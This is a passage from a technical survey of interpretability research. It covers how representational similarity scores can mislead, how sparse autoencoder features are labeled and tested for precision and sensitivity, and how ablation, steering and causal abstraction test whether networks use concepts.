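Most networks compute many things at once, and a similarity score gives the most weight to whatever changes the activations most. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to answer two separate yes-or-no questions about a string of ones and zeros. The easy question could be answered from a weighted sum of the inputs, while the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new strings, and it read both answers from its last hidden layer in the same way. But the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%. Because average squared distance is proportional to variance, the easy answer contributed roughly ten times as much to the squared distances between strings.

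Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can be badly misleading about what a network computes. Under RSA, a network trained on both an easy and a hard question looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard questions matched each other less well than they matched networks trained on easy questions about the same inputs, even though the latter could not answer the hard questions at all.

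Part of the reason is that features learned early take up more variance, and networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard question first narrowed the gap. The rest of the reason is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in many ways. For example, two networks could both correctly detect when exactly one of two switches is on, but have different tables of similarities. One could have a unit for "only the left" and a unit for "only the right", which makes the both-on and both-off cases look identical. The other could have a unit for "at least one" and a unit for "both", which makes the left-only and right-only cases look identical.

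A match between a network and people could likewise rest on a few easy features that almost any network learns. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this may be why vision networks of different designs match brain recordings about equally well. They doubt that a better metric would solve the problem, because a metric that ignored variance would count every direction equally, and most directions in a network's activations are noise.

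In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built a case in which the shared feature was plainly irrelevant. They added a small patch to each training photograph, whose position indicated the category, and networks learned to rely on the patch so completely that they did no better than chance without it. They chose the positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in macaque visual cortex. On photographs with patches, these networks matched the macaque recordings as well as normally trained networks did.

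They then stopped tailoring the markers and arranged single-pixel markers by ordinary category structure, with the markers for faces near those for bodies and far from those for inanimate objects. The networks matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as normal networks did, but scored significantly lower when the markers were placed randomly. This result is more serious than the macaque one because textures and colors in ordinary photographs could follow the same hierarchy without anyone planning it. Dujmović and colleagues have not shown that such a confound explains any published match. They object to inferences about mechanism rather than to RSA itself.

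In principle, a system's geometry may reveal nothing about what it computes. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of *homomorphic encryption*, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version works for addition. The owner of the numbers 5 and 7 adds a secret key to each, say 40 and 13, and hands over 45 and 20. A stranger adds these to get 65, and the owner subtracts both keys to recover 12. Full schemes can carry out any algebraic calculation on encrypted data, and each intermediate result is also encrypted. Distances between the encrypted numbers reflect the keys, so a researcher who measured them would find no trace of the underlying calculation. Such schemes are too slow for many uses, and Lampinen and colleagues think similar practical limits may push brains and trained networks toward simpler formats.

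### Equal scores, different organization

The standard scores also don't measure how the work is divided among individual units. To change that division, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small image networks to recognize handwritten digits and gave some of them an additional objective that made units with the same preferred digit respond alike. Most units in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees, while most in the altered networks responded mainly to one. Both kinds of network were about 98.5% accurate.

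To measure the change, they treated each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the images, and compared the shapes of the resulting clouds. They ran 20 networks of each kind:

| Measure | Ordinary | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of unit organization | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

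None of the three standard scores differed by a statistically significant amount, but the similarity of unit organization fell by almost half. Specialist networks also relied on more separate sets of units for different digits.

How much this difference in organization matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Rotating the activations also changes what every unit responds to, but if the readout rotates with them, the network computes exactly the same function, so a difference in organization does not by itself show a difference in computation. The drop on blurred images is better evidence because it is a difference in behavior that did not show up in the standard scores, though it is small and both kinds of network did poorly. The difference in organization matters even if the computation is the same to someone who wants to find the units responsible for a behavior and apply the finding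 to another network. Bertram and colleagues do not claim that their measure identifies causal circuits.

Number representations in language models are a cleaner case of similar structure with different uses. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent the integers from 0 to 999 before any further processing. Fourier analysis, which finds patterns that repeat at regular intervals, showed peaks at intervals of 2, 5 and 10 in every system studied. A peak at 10 suggests that the model represents the last digit, since it means the embeddings of 3, 13 and 23 have something in common. Several earlier researchers had concluded from such peaks that models had learned this kind of structure.

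On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a probe trained to read the last digit from the embeddings scored 85 for a transformer, the standard design for language models, and 78 for Gated DeltaNet, a recent alternative. The probe stayed at chance for an LSTM, an older design, even though the LSTM was trained on the same text and had a larger peak at 10 than the transformer.

The peak depends only on the average position of the numbers that share a last digit. Suppose the embedding of a number is its last digit plus B times the remaining digits, so that 31 becomes 1 + 3B. If B is 0.001, every number ending in 4 lies close to 4, and the last digit is easy to read. If B is 1, 4, 13, 22 and 31 all become 4. The averages for the ten digits are as evenly spaced as before, so the peak remains, but the last digit can no longer be read. Fu and colleagues proved that a peak of some kind is necessary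 for a linear probe to work but never sufficient.

The peaks need not come from learning anything about arithmetic, since a count of how often each number occurs in the text has them too. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, the transformer still had the peaks, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. That transformer also learned addition markedly more slowly afterwards than one trained on the original text, even though both had the peaks.

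### Language models that agree inside and answer differently

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for the same gap in reasoning. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 language models, with two larger ones as a check, and used CKA to compare the models' activations. Pairs of models that gave different answers to a problem had more similar activations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Activations were also more similar on problems that most of the models failed (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, with lower similarity on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89), perhaps because there are fewer correct ways to do arithmetic than to answer a question about everyday life.

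The similarity was concentrated in the earlier layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode their input similarly but then process it differently.

That conclusion is plausible, but some of the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Untrained models with random weights had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high CKA doesn't show that two models have learned anything in common. The paper also argues that the information the models share has almost no effect on their answers. Its evidence comes from a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly. The probe was 66% accurate when transferred from one model to another, but always guessing the more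 common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Ablating the probe's directions changed only 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models solved, but 5.5% on the 224 problems that at least ten of them solved. A model also doesn't need to represent whether it will be right to answer a question, so this ablation reveals little about how it uses the rest of the shared geometry.

### When geometry does bear on function

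The proof in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity seems to contradict all this, but its definitions remove the conflict. If Z₁ and Z₂ are two networks' activations and Y is the answer to a task, the networks are functionally similar on that task when

I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = 0.

Two networks' activations carry the same information about an answer Y if someone who knows either activation learns nothing more about Y from the other. Representational similarity is the same condition with the whole input X in place of Y. If the input determines the answer, then Y is a function of X, so representationally similar networks also carry the same information about Y.

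The definitions leave out the network's own readout, so the poison warning and the warning about red things count as functionally similar for both tasks because their activations are identical. The copying and stretching networks count as representationally similar because either activation can be computed from the other, even though the distances are 2 and 2 in the copying network and 0.2 and 20 in the stretching network. The theorem is therefore compatible with both kinds of mismatch between geometry and computation.

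The paper does connect shared information with geometry, by limiting how one activation may be converted into the other. If only rotation and uniform scaling are allowed, the stretching network no longer counts as equivalent to the copying one. Across pairs of layers in simple image networks, CKA and RSA closely tracked how well one layer could be reconstructed from the other under that limit (R² = 0.937 and 0.912). When reconstruction was nearly perfect, one network's later layers could almost always work from the other's activations, after a trained conversion, with almost no loss of accuracy. But many pairs with quite different geometry also passed that test. The experiments covered only image classifiers, none of them transformers.

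Researchers can also treat geometry as a specific hypothesis about how a network solves a problem, and test it by changing the geometry. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, did this with a game in which a player sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right" and learns whether that was correct. Occasionally, all the correct answers reverse without warning. After one mistake, someone who has understood the game can reverse the other three answers too, while someone who has memorized the words must relearn each one. People showed this kind of inference in a larger share of sessions than the models did.

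Earlier recordings from the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, had linked such inference to a pattern in which switching rules shifts the activity in a similar direction for every word. Zeng and Wang looked for this pattern in open models. A probe trained to detect the current rule on some words and tested on others was right 85% of the time in sessions with inference and 75% in sessions without. The word the model had just seen could be read from its activity almost perfectly in both. Before the next word appeared, a similar test could identify the rule about 90% of the time even in sessions without inference, so the models often represented the rule but did not use it.

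They then trained models only to make the shifts in activations parallel, with no training on the text of the game. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Applying the constraint to the middle or higher layers produced most of the gain, while applying it to the lower layers had little effect. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between two tables, because the researchers changed the geometry and the behavior changed too. But the constraint was computed from labels for the rule in force, so the training may also have taught the models to track the rule more reliably. Ordinary training on transcripts of the game raised the share further, to 76.1%, and also made the shifts more parallel, even though it did not include the constraint.

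## Shared concepts: how features are given human names and how the names are tested

To find out whether any part of a network stands for "poisonous" or "deception", researchers can start from the concept and search the activations for it. Or they can split the activations into features without any concept in mind and name the features afterwards.

### From a concept to a direction

The usual way to search for a concept is to train a probe. For "deception", a researcher collects passages that people have marked as deceptive or honest, runs them through the network and records the activation h for each. The probe estimates the probability that a passage is deceptive as

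p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and training adjusts the direction w and the number b until the estimates fit the marks. The direction w then serves as a *concept vector* for deception. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the honest passages from that of the deceptive ones. If the deceptive average is (3, 1) and the honest average is (1, 1), the concept vector is (2, 0).

A probe starts from a chosen concept, so its direction already has a name, but researchers still have to check that the direction tracks the concept. In a layer of 2,304 numbers, a probe can almost always fit any labels on 2,305 passages, even ones assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore test probes on passages that weren't used in training. This test can still mislead if the old and new passages share an irrelevant pattern. If every deceptive passage came from an email and every honest one from a newspaper,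 a direction for "email" would pass. A better test includes honest emails and deceptive news stories. Probes also find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for.

### From features to names

Many units respond to unrelated things, such as parts of cats and parts of cars, which makes it hard to find concepts nobody thought of by looking at single units. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, units respond this way because networks represent more features than they have units. On this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the directions can overlap with little harm because few features are present at once.

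A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It encodes an activation h as a longer list z, with one number per feature, and then decodes z into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of the matrix W_dec is one feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_j.

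The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is the total activity of the features, weighted by λ. Penalizing activity pushes most entries of z to zero, so a few features account for each activation. Some newer versions, called TopK, instead keep only the K largest entries.

This loss does not refer to human concepts. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for "poisonous", (0, 1) for "mushroom" and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation for a death cap is (1.2, 1.6). The SAE can rebuild it exactly from 1.2 of "poisonous" and 1.6 of "mushroom", a total activity of 2.8, or from 2 of the third direction alone. The penalty favors the third direction because its total activity is lower. A person would probably label that direction "poisonous mushroom". The "poisonous" feature then stays at zero for the death cap, even though death caps are poisonous. Researchers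 call this *feature absorption*. In a related problem, *feature splitting*, a single concept breaks up into several narrower features.

To label a feature, a person can read the inputs that activate it most and describe what they have in common. SAEs often have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually give this job to a language model and have another check the result. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version of the procedure:

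1. They drew 200 features at random from an SAE, leaving out any that were almost never active.
2. For each feature, they showed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, up to 15 of the text sequences that activated it most and asked for a short description.
3. They assembled 100 test sequences, of which 50 activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 were random sequences that did not.
4. A separate copy of the model read only the description and predicted, for each sequence, whether the feature would be active.
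5. The share of correct predictions was the label's score.

### Precision and sensitivity

A label implies that the feature is active on every case of the concept and on no others. *Precision* is the share of the feature's active cases that belong to the concept, and *sensitivity* is the share of the concept's cases on which the feature is active. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages are deceptive, and that a feature labeled "deception" is active on 50 passages, 45 of them deceptive. Its precision is 45/50 = 90%, but its sensitivity is 45/100 = 45%. The two are often combined as F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity), which is 60% here.

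The 55 missed passages would barely lower the label's score under the labeling procedure above. Of the 50 activating sequences, 45 would be deceptive. Only 55 of the 950 inactive passages are deceptive, so the 50 inactive sequences would include about three deceptive ones. A model that recognized deception perfectly would get about 92 of the 100 predictions right, giving the label a score of about 92% despite a sensitivity of 45%.

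Precision depends on how common the concept is. Suppose only one passage in a thousand is deceptive, and the feature is active on the same proportions of deceptive and honest passages as before. Among 100,000 passages, it would be active on 45 of the 100 deceptive ones and 555 of the 99,900 honest ones, so its precision would be 7.5%.

Tests with human participants can also be too easy. In one established design, people see images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have dropped to chance, 50%, but participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, apparently by working out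 what the feature was not about. Participants' confidence is also an unreliable measure of how interpretable a feature is. When people described features in their own words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, although independent descriptions of its features agreed with one another least.

### Testing whether a feature covers its concept

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without using labels. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the ten activated the feature. In early trials they included the automatic label in the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They suspect the labels were sometimes too general.

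Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were common enough, and reliable enough on short excerpts, to test. Among these, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those 1,347 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The new texts do not seem to be the cause, because annotators who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of held-back real examples. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. It also fell with dictionary size in all seven types of SAE that they compared.

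Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, though 82 of 1,347 is only 6%. A bigger concern is that the new texts imitate the feature's own examples. If a feature labeled "deception" is active only on investment fraud, the language model will write ten texts about investment fraud, and the feature may score 100% even though it is inactive on forged letters and false alibis. The test therefore measures how well a feature covers the pattern in its examples, which may be much narrower than its label.

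To test a feature against the word, researchers need examples that people have annotated without reference to the feature. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes annotated for 80 kinds of object. For each attribute, they looked for the SAE feature with the highest F1. To allow for splitting, they also tried combining up to three features. After picking one, they set aside the images it covered and picked the feature that best matched the rest, stopping when the combined F1 no longer rose. In the deception example, adding a second feature that is active on 40 of the 55 missed passages and on five additional honest passages would raise F1 from 60% to 87%.

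Combinations of features matched the annotations better than single features did. But on the bird photographs, every type of SAE scored well below simple probes trained on the same activations. The activations therefore contained more information about the attributes than the SAEs' features captured.

A feature can also match an attribute by accident, for example if striped birds tend to sit among reeds. To rule this out, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. In 2,933 pairs, a single attribute of a bird changed, such as a plain breast becoming spotted. In another 2,534, an object disappeared from a scene. In the spotted breast example, features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. The score for the birds is the average change in the features that should switch on minus the average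 change in those that should switch off. It is 2 if the features respond as expected in every pair and 0 if they don't respond systematically.

Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than an untrained SAE or random activations, which both scored close to zero. Three measures from earlier research did not reliably separate trained from untrained SAEs, and one of them rated the untrained SAE higher. As TopK dictionaries grew to 2,048 features, they matched the annotated bird attributes better, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply, as one would expect if larger dictionaries contain more accidental matches. The bird edits are imperfect, since a blind recheck rejected about one in ten of the pairs that an automatic filter had passed. The edits also change only the picture, so they test what a feature tracks, not whether later layers use it.

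### How well do random features score?

Korznikov and colleagues tested what label scores are worth by making part of the SAE random. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features on a layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the features' directions are random and never change.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
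- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.

The soft-frozen SAE came close to the ordinary one. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90, and it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%. It did at least as well on a test of editing facts by changing features. Another test picks the single feature that best separates texts by a concept such as sentiment or profession, and with so many features to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck. At one setting, even the SAE with a fully frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE, with 70% accuracy where guessing gives 50%.

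These results count against the tests, but they count less against SAEs than they might seem to. A soft-frozen direction can still learn a lot. If r is its random starting direction and t is any direction at right angles to r, it can move to 0.8r + 0.6t, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even when the decoder is fully frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, which is all that a label describes.

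For labels, the frozen encoder is therefore the most informative comparison, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features having a label score above 0.7. But a language model still found fairly predictive descriptions for those features even though their encoder weights were random, so a few well-chosen examples of neatly labeled features are poor evidence for an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. The edited images of Klotz and colleagues may be a stricter test, but so far they have only distinguished trained SAEs from a wholly untrained one, which is an easier comparison.

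### Are the features the network's own?

A feature with an accurate label may still be a product of the SAE rather than a unit the network uses. In the death cap example, the two features "poisonous" and "mushroom" together described the activation as well as the single feature "poisonous mushroom" did, and the sparsity penalty determined which description the SAE used.

Artificial data lets researchers check an SAE against a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct level of sparsity. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A closely related type, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200, although it accounted for about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much more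 common than others, as in real networks, each of the four types accounted for 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can thus approximate activations quite well while missing nearly every rare feature.

The true features of a real network are not known, but researchers can check whether different SAEs agree. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, and Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs do not find a canonical set of units. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) questions, based on this inconsistency, whether SAEs recover the true decomposition at all.

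Some features may also have no human name. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that labels describe the inputs that activate a feature but not what it then contributes to the computation. They calculated directly from the weights which output words each feature promotes. In two Gemma-2 models, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled", though that share depends on thresholds the researchers chose. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost nothing in the early layers to more than half in the last, while early features were more often tied to particular input words. Other features may have roles inside the network that no everyday word describes.

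Defenders of SAEs can reply that a feature for "dog" in one dictionary and a set of features for breeds in another may both be accurate, like maps at different scales. This is a good answer to splitting but not to absorption, which leaves the "dog" feature inactive on poodles. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, are designed to prevent both problems, but Tian and colleagues found that their sensitivity also declines as they grow.

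Some evidence also suggests that SAEs recover real features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, reasoned that two networks could have the same features but mix them differently across their units. If a unit in one network mixes three independent features equally, its correlation with a unit for just one of them is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks have the feature. Undoing the mixture should therefore reveal a closer match. They trained pairs of image classifiers in two designs, with the networks in each pair differing only in their random starting weights, and found that SAE features usually matched across a pair better than raw units did. The match improved at both layers tested in a vision transformer, but in the other design it improved at a deep layer and worsened at an intermediate one.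 The researchers acknowledge that the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones. Both SAEs in a pair were also trained on the same images with the same loss, which could by itself produce some of the agreement.

A more pragmatic defense is that a feature used to detect deception only has to detect deception, regardless of the feature's origin. This is reasonable if someone has measured the feature's precision and sensitivity on actual cases of deception. But even if no feature in a dictionary deserves the label "deception", the network may still represent deception in a way that this particular SAE split up or missed.

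### Comparing two networks concept by concept

Named features let researchers examine which concepts two networks share, whereas CKA and RSA give only a single similarity score. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) split each image network's activations into concepts, then tried to predict the strength of each concept in one network from the other's activations. In their illustration, two networks share a concept for the sky behind a blue jay, but one has a concept for the bird's tail that the other represents poorly.

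Being able to predict a concept from another network's activations is not the same as finding a matching feature there. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish *translation*, which means reconstructing one network's activations from the other's features, from *concept consistency*, which means that the features themselves match one to one. They trained SAEs for three vision networks with different additions to the usual loss and scored both properties:

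| Added to the loss | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Training for one property did little to improve the other. The researchers also showed people images that strongly activated a feature and asked which of two sets came from its counterpart in another network. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features that scored well as for features from SAEs trained without either addition. People can therefore see the matches, but the table shows that how researchers train the SAEs strongly affects whether two networks appear to have matching concepts.

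### Does human-like geometry make features easier to name?

Human similarity judgments can also yield dimensions with names. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) applied the same algorithm to the human odd-one-out choices on THINGS and to 20 million choices simulated from the activations of VGG-16, an older image classifier. The algorithm produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly semantic, such as being food, mainly visual, such as being round or green, or a mixture. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed dimensions had a much larger share in VGG-16 and four other networks.

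Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to name, and images generated to score high on a dimension showed the property in its label. But when Mahner and colleagues compared these dimensions directly with the human ones, the network's dimensions only approximated the named properties and tracked them less consistently. A label that fits a dimension's highest-scoring images may not fit its lower-scoring ones. Networks do have semantic dimensions, however. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that the dimensions that recur most widely across 162 networks capture high-level conceptual properties of objects.

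Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, tested whether networks with more human-like geometry have features that people understand better. Participants saw a visualization of an SAE feature, with maps of where it was active, and predicted where it would be active in a new image. Fine-grained agreement with human similarity judgments was high in all the vision transformers tested and did not predict how well people did. Coarse agreement, on broad semantic differences, correlated more strongly with how well they did.

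*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a longer study by some of the same researchers, covers six networks and 377 participants. People's success at locating a network's features had a correlation of 0.84 with the network's agreement with human judgments of coarse similarity on THINGS. On a second dataset the correlation was 0.71, which was not statistically significant. For fine similarity, the correlations were −0.41 on one dataset and 0.20 on another, neither significant. Six networks is a very small sample. People's success correlated more strongly (0.91) with how concentrated a feature's activity was in one part of the image, perhaps because a small target is easier to point to.

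The effect of training with labels is also unsettled. In the same study, people located features better in a network trained with labels than in networks of similar size trained without labels or on images with text. But *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) compared four vision transformers concept by concept and found that more supervision tends to reduce the semantic organization of a network's representations. The two results may be compatible, since a person can learn to locate a feature in a network whose concepts are poorly organized overall.

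A link between coarse geometry and nameable features is plausible. If a network separates animals clearly from vehicles, an SAE can account for much of the variance with features that follow that division, and people already have words for both groups. The retraining that Muttenthaler and colleagues used to bring networks closer to people on broad distinctions could test this link. If it also makes the networks' features easier to name, the correlation across six networks will have a causal explanation.

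## Shared causal roles: testing whether a concept is used, and used as people use it

An accurate label for a feature, such as "poisonous", does not show whether a network uses the feature, or whether it uses the feature as people do. Ablation and steering test only whether the network uses it.

### Removing features and adding them

Arithmetic illustrates what each of these two tests can establish. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They traced much of the computation to 28 units in one layer, about 0.2% of the units in that part of the layer. Setting those 28 to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting all the others in that part of the layer to zero left accuracy at 86%. The model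 therefore relies on these units for addition, and on little else in that part of the layer.

To steer the model, the researchers used directions that encode the running total. When asked which month is four months after March, the model adds 4 and 3 and turns the total, 7, into July. If the researchers change the directions to encode 6, the model should answer June. Across many prompts, its answers did shift to the month matching the new total. But the researchers had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the natural one, which suggests to them that these directions alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

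Ablation and steering can both mislead. Ablating a feature can lower accuracy just by damaging the network, so careful researchers also remove other features that are about equally active and compare the damage. Ablating a feature that the network normally uses can also leave its behavior unchanged, if another part of the network holds the same information. Steering along a direction can produce a behavior even if that direction normally plays little part in it, especially when the push is much stronger than anything an ordinary input would cause.

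### One feature in many contexts

An effect in one context may not carry over to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE feature in many contexts and compared the results. They worked with Gemma-2-2B and three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. For feature j in context c, the effect of removal is

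Δ_j(c) = φ(D(z − z_j e_j)) − φ(D(z)).

z lists the activity of every SAE feature in that context, and z_j e_j is the part that belongs to feature j. D is the SAE's decoder, and φ is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into a score for every possible next word. Δ_j(c) lists the change in each word's score, which is positive for words that become more likely when the feature is removed. Both terms use the SAE's approximation of the activation, so errors in that approximation aren't mistaken for effects of the feature.

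Removing a feature always pushes the layer's activation in the same direction, but later layers can turn that push into quite different changes in the output. To measure how consistent the changes are, Hoang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity of Δ_j over all pairs of contexts. Suppose the vocabulary is "France", "apple" and "car". If removing a feature changes the scores by (−2, 0, 0) in one context and (−1, 0, 0) in another, the similarity is 1. Removing a feature that helps the model copy a word might instead change the scores by (0, −2, 0) when the word is "apple" and (0, 0, −2) when it is "car", so the similarity is 0.

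They call a feature *value-like* if it is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, and *pointer-like* if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying. To find value-like features, they looked for the smallest set whose transfer from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris would change the country to Japan but not facts such as the continent. To find pointer-like features, they used four tasks: copying from a sequence of random words, looking up labels defined in the prompt, completing rules about invented things ("every storpist is a stopin") and translating words. Translation is a mixed case because the model must also know the words. They kept features that were active in at least 90% of examples and across at least 90% of prompt groups.

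Removing the pointer-like features reduced accuracy more than removing control features with similar activity in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. In one SAE, removing nine pointer-like features reduced accuracy at looking up labels from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine controls left it at 93.6% on average. Where the effect was weakest, accuracy only fell to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the controls.

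Their effects were nonetheless inconsistent. Of the 239 pointer-like features, counted separately for each task, only three changed the output in a single consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few dimensions. The rest were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns tested. Value-like features were more orderly, with 14% to 36% of those with enough data showing some low-dimensional structure, depending on the type of SAE. But only 25 of 10,632 had a single consistent direction. A feature can therefore have a clear label and contribute to the model's answers without giving developers a reliable way to steer the model.

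These numbers come from one layer of one small model, with at most 64 contexts per feature. The two groups were also selected differently, which may explain part of the difference between them.

A concept can play a systematic causal role even if its effects differ between contexts. A person who thinks that a mushroom is poisonous will answer "no" to "Can I eat this?" and "yes" to "Should I wash my hands after touching it?" The same belief makes "yes" less likely as an answer to the first question and more likely as an answer to the second. Averaging effects over contexts cannot distinguish this kind of variation from noise, but testing a hypothesis about the steps of the reasoning can, because the hypothesis predicts a particular effect for each context.

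### Predicting the result of a swap

*Causal abstraction* makes such hypotheses testable. The researcher writes down an algorithm, such as a short program with named variables, and proposes which part of the network's activations stands for each variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects:

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i).

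The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to those variables. Changing the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

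1. Run the network on a *base* input, (1, 2, 3). Here S is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. Run it on a *source* input, (4, 5, 6). Here S is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the part of the activation that supposedly holds S with the same part from the source run.
4. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

Neither input alone has the answer 12, so the network can't get it by repeating an answer from one of the two runs. But one success proves little about whether the replaced part holds a + b, because the answer would also be 12 if it held b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (2 + 10). A source of (4, 6, 9) separates the three hypotheses, because the answer would then be 13 for a + b, 16 for b + c and 15 for a + c.

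Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. This average can hide a pattern in the failures. For example, the network might follow the algorithm only when the sum S is below 10. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes a method for identifying the inputs on which an abstraction holds, so that researchers can use the failures to improve the hypothesis.

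The test also requires researchers to specify a complete algorithm before they study the network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticizes this requirement because it restricts the method to tasks that someone can specify in full. Addition is such a task, but no one has yet fully specified how to decide what to tell a user about a mushroom.

### Finding where a variable lies

The four steps assume the researcher knows which part of the activation to swap, but often no single unit holds the variable. Suppose a layer of the adding network has two units, with values S + 2c and S − 2c, and the network's answer is 0.75 times the first plus 0.25 times the second. The answer is then always S + c, the correct sum. The base input gives the activation (9, −3) and the source input gives (21, −3).

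| Part taken from the source run | New activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | (9, −3) | 6 |
| First unit | (21, −3) | 15 |
| Second unit | (9, −3) | 6 |
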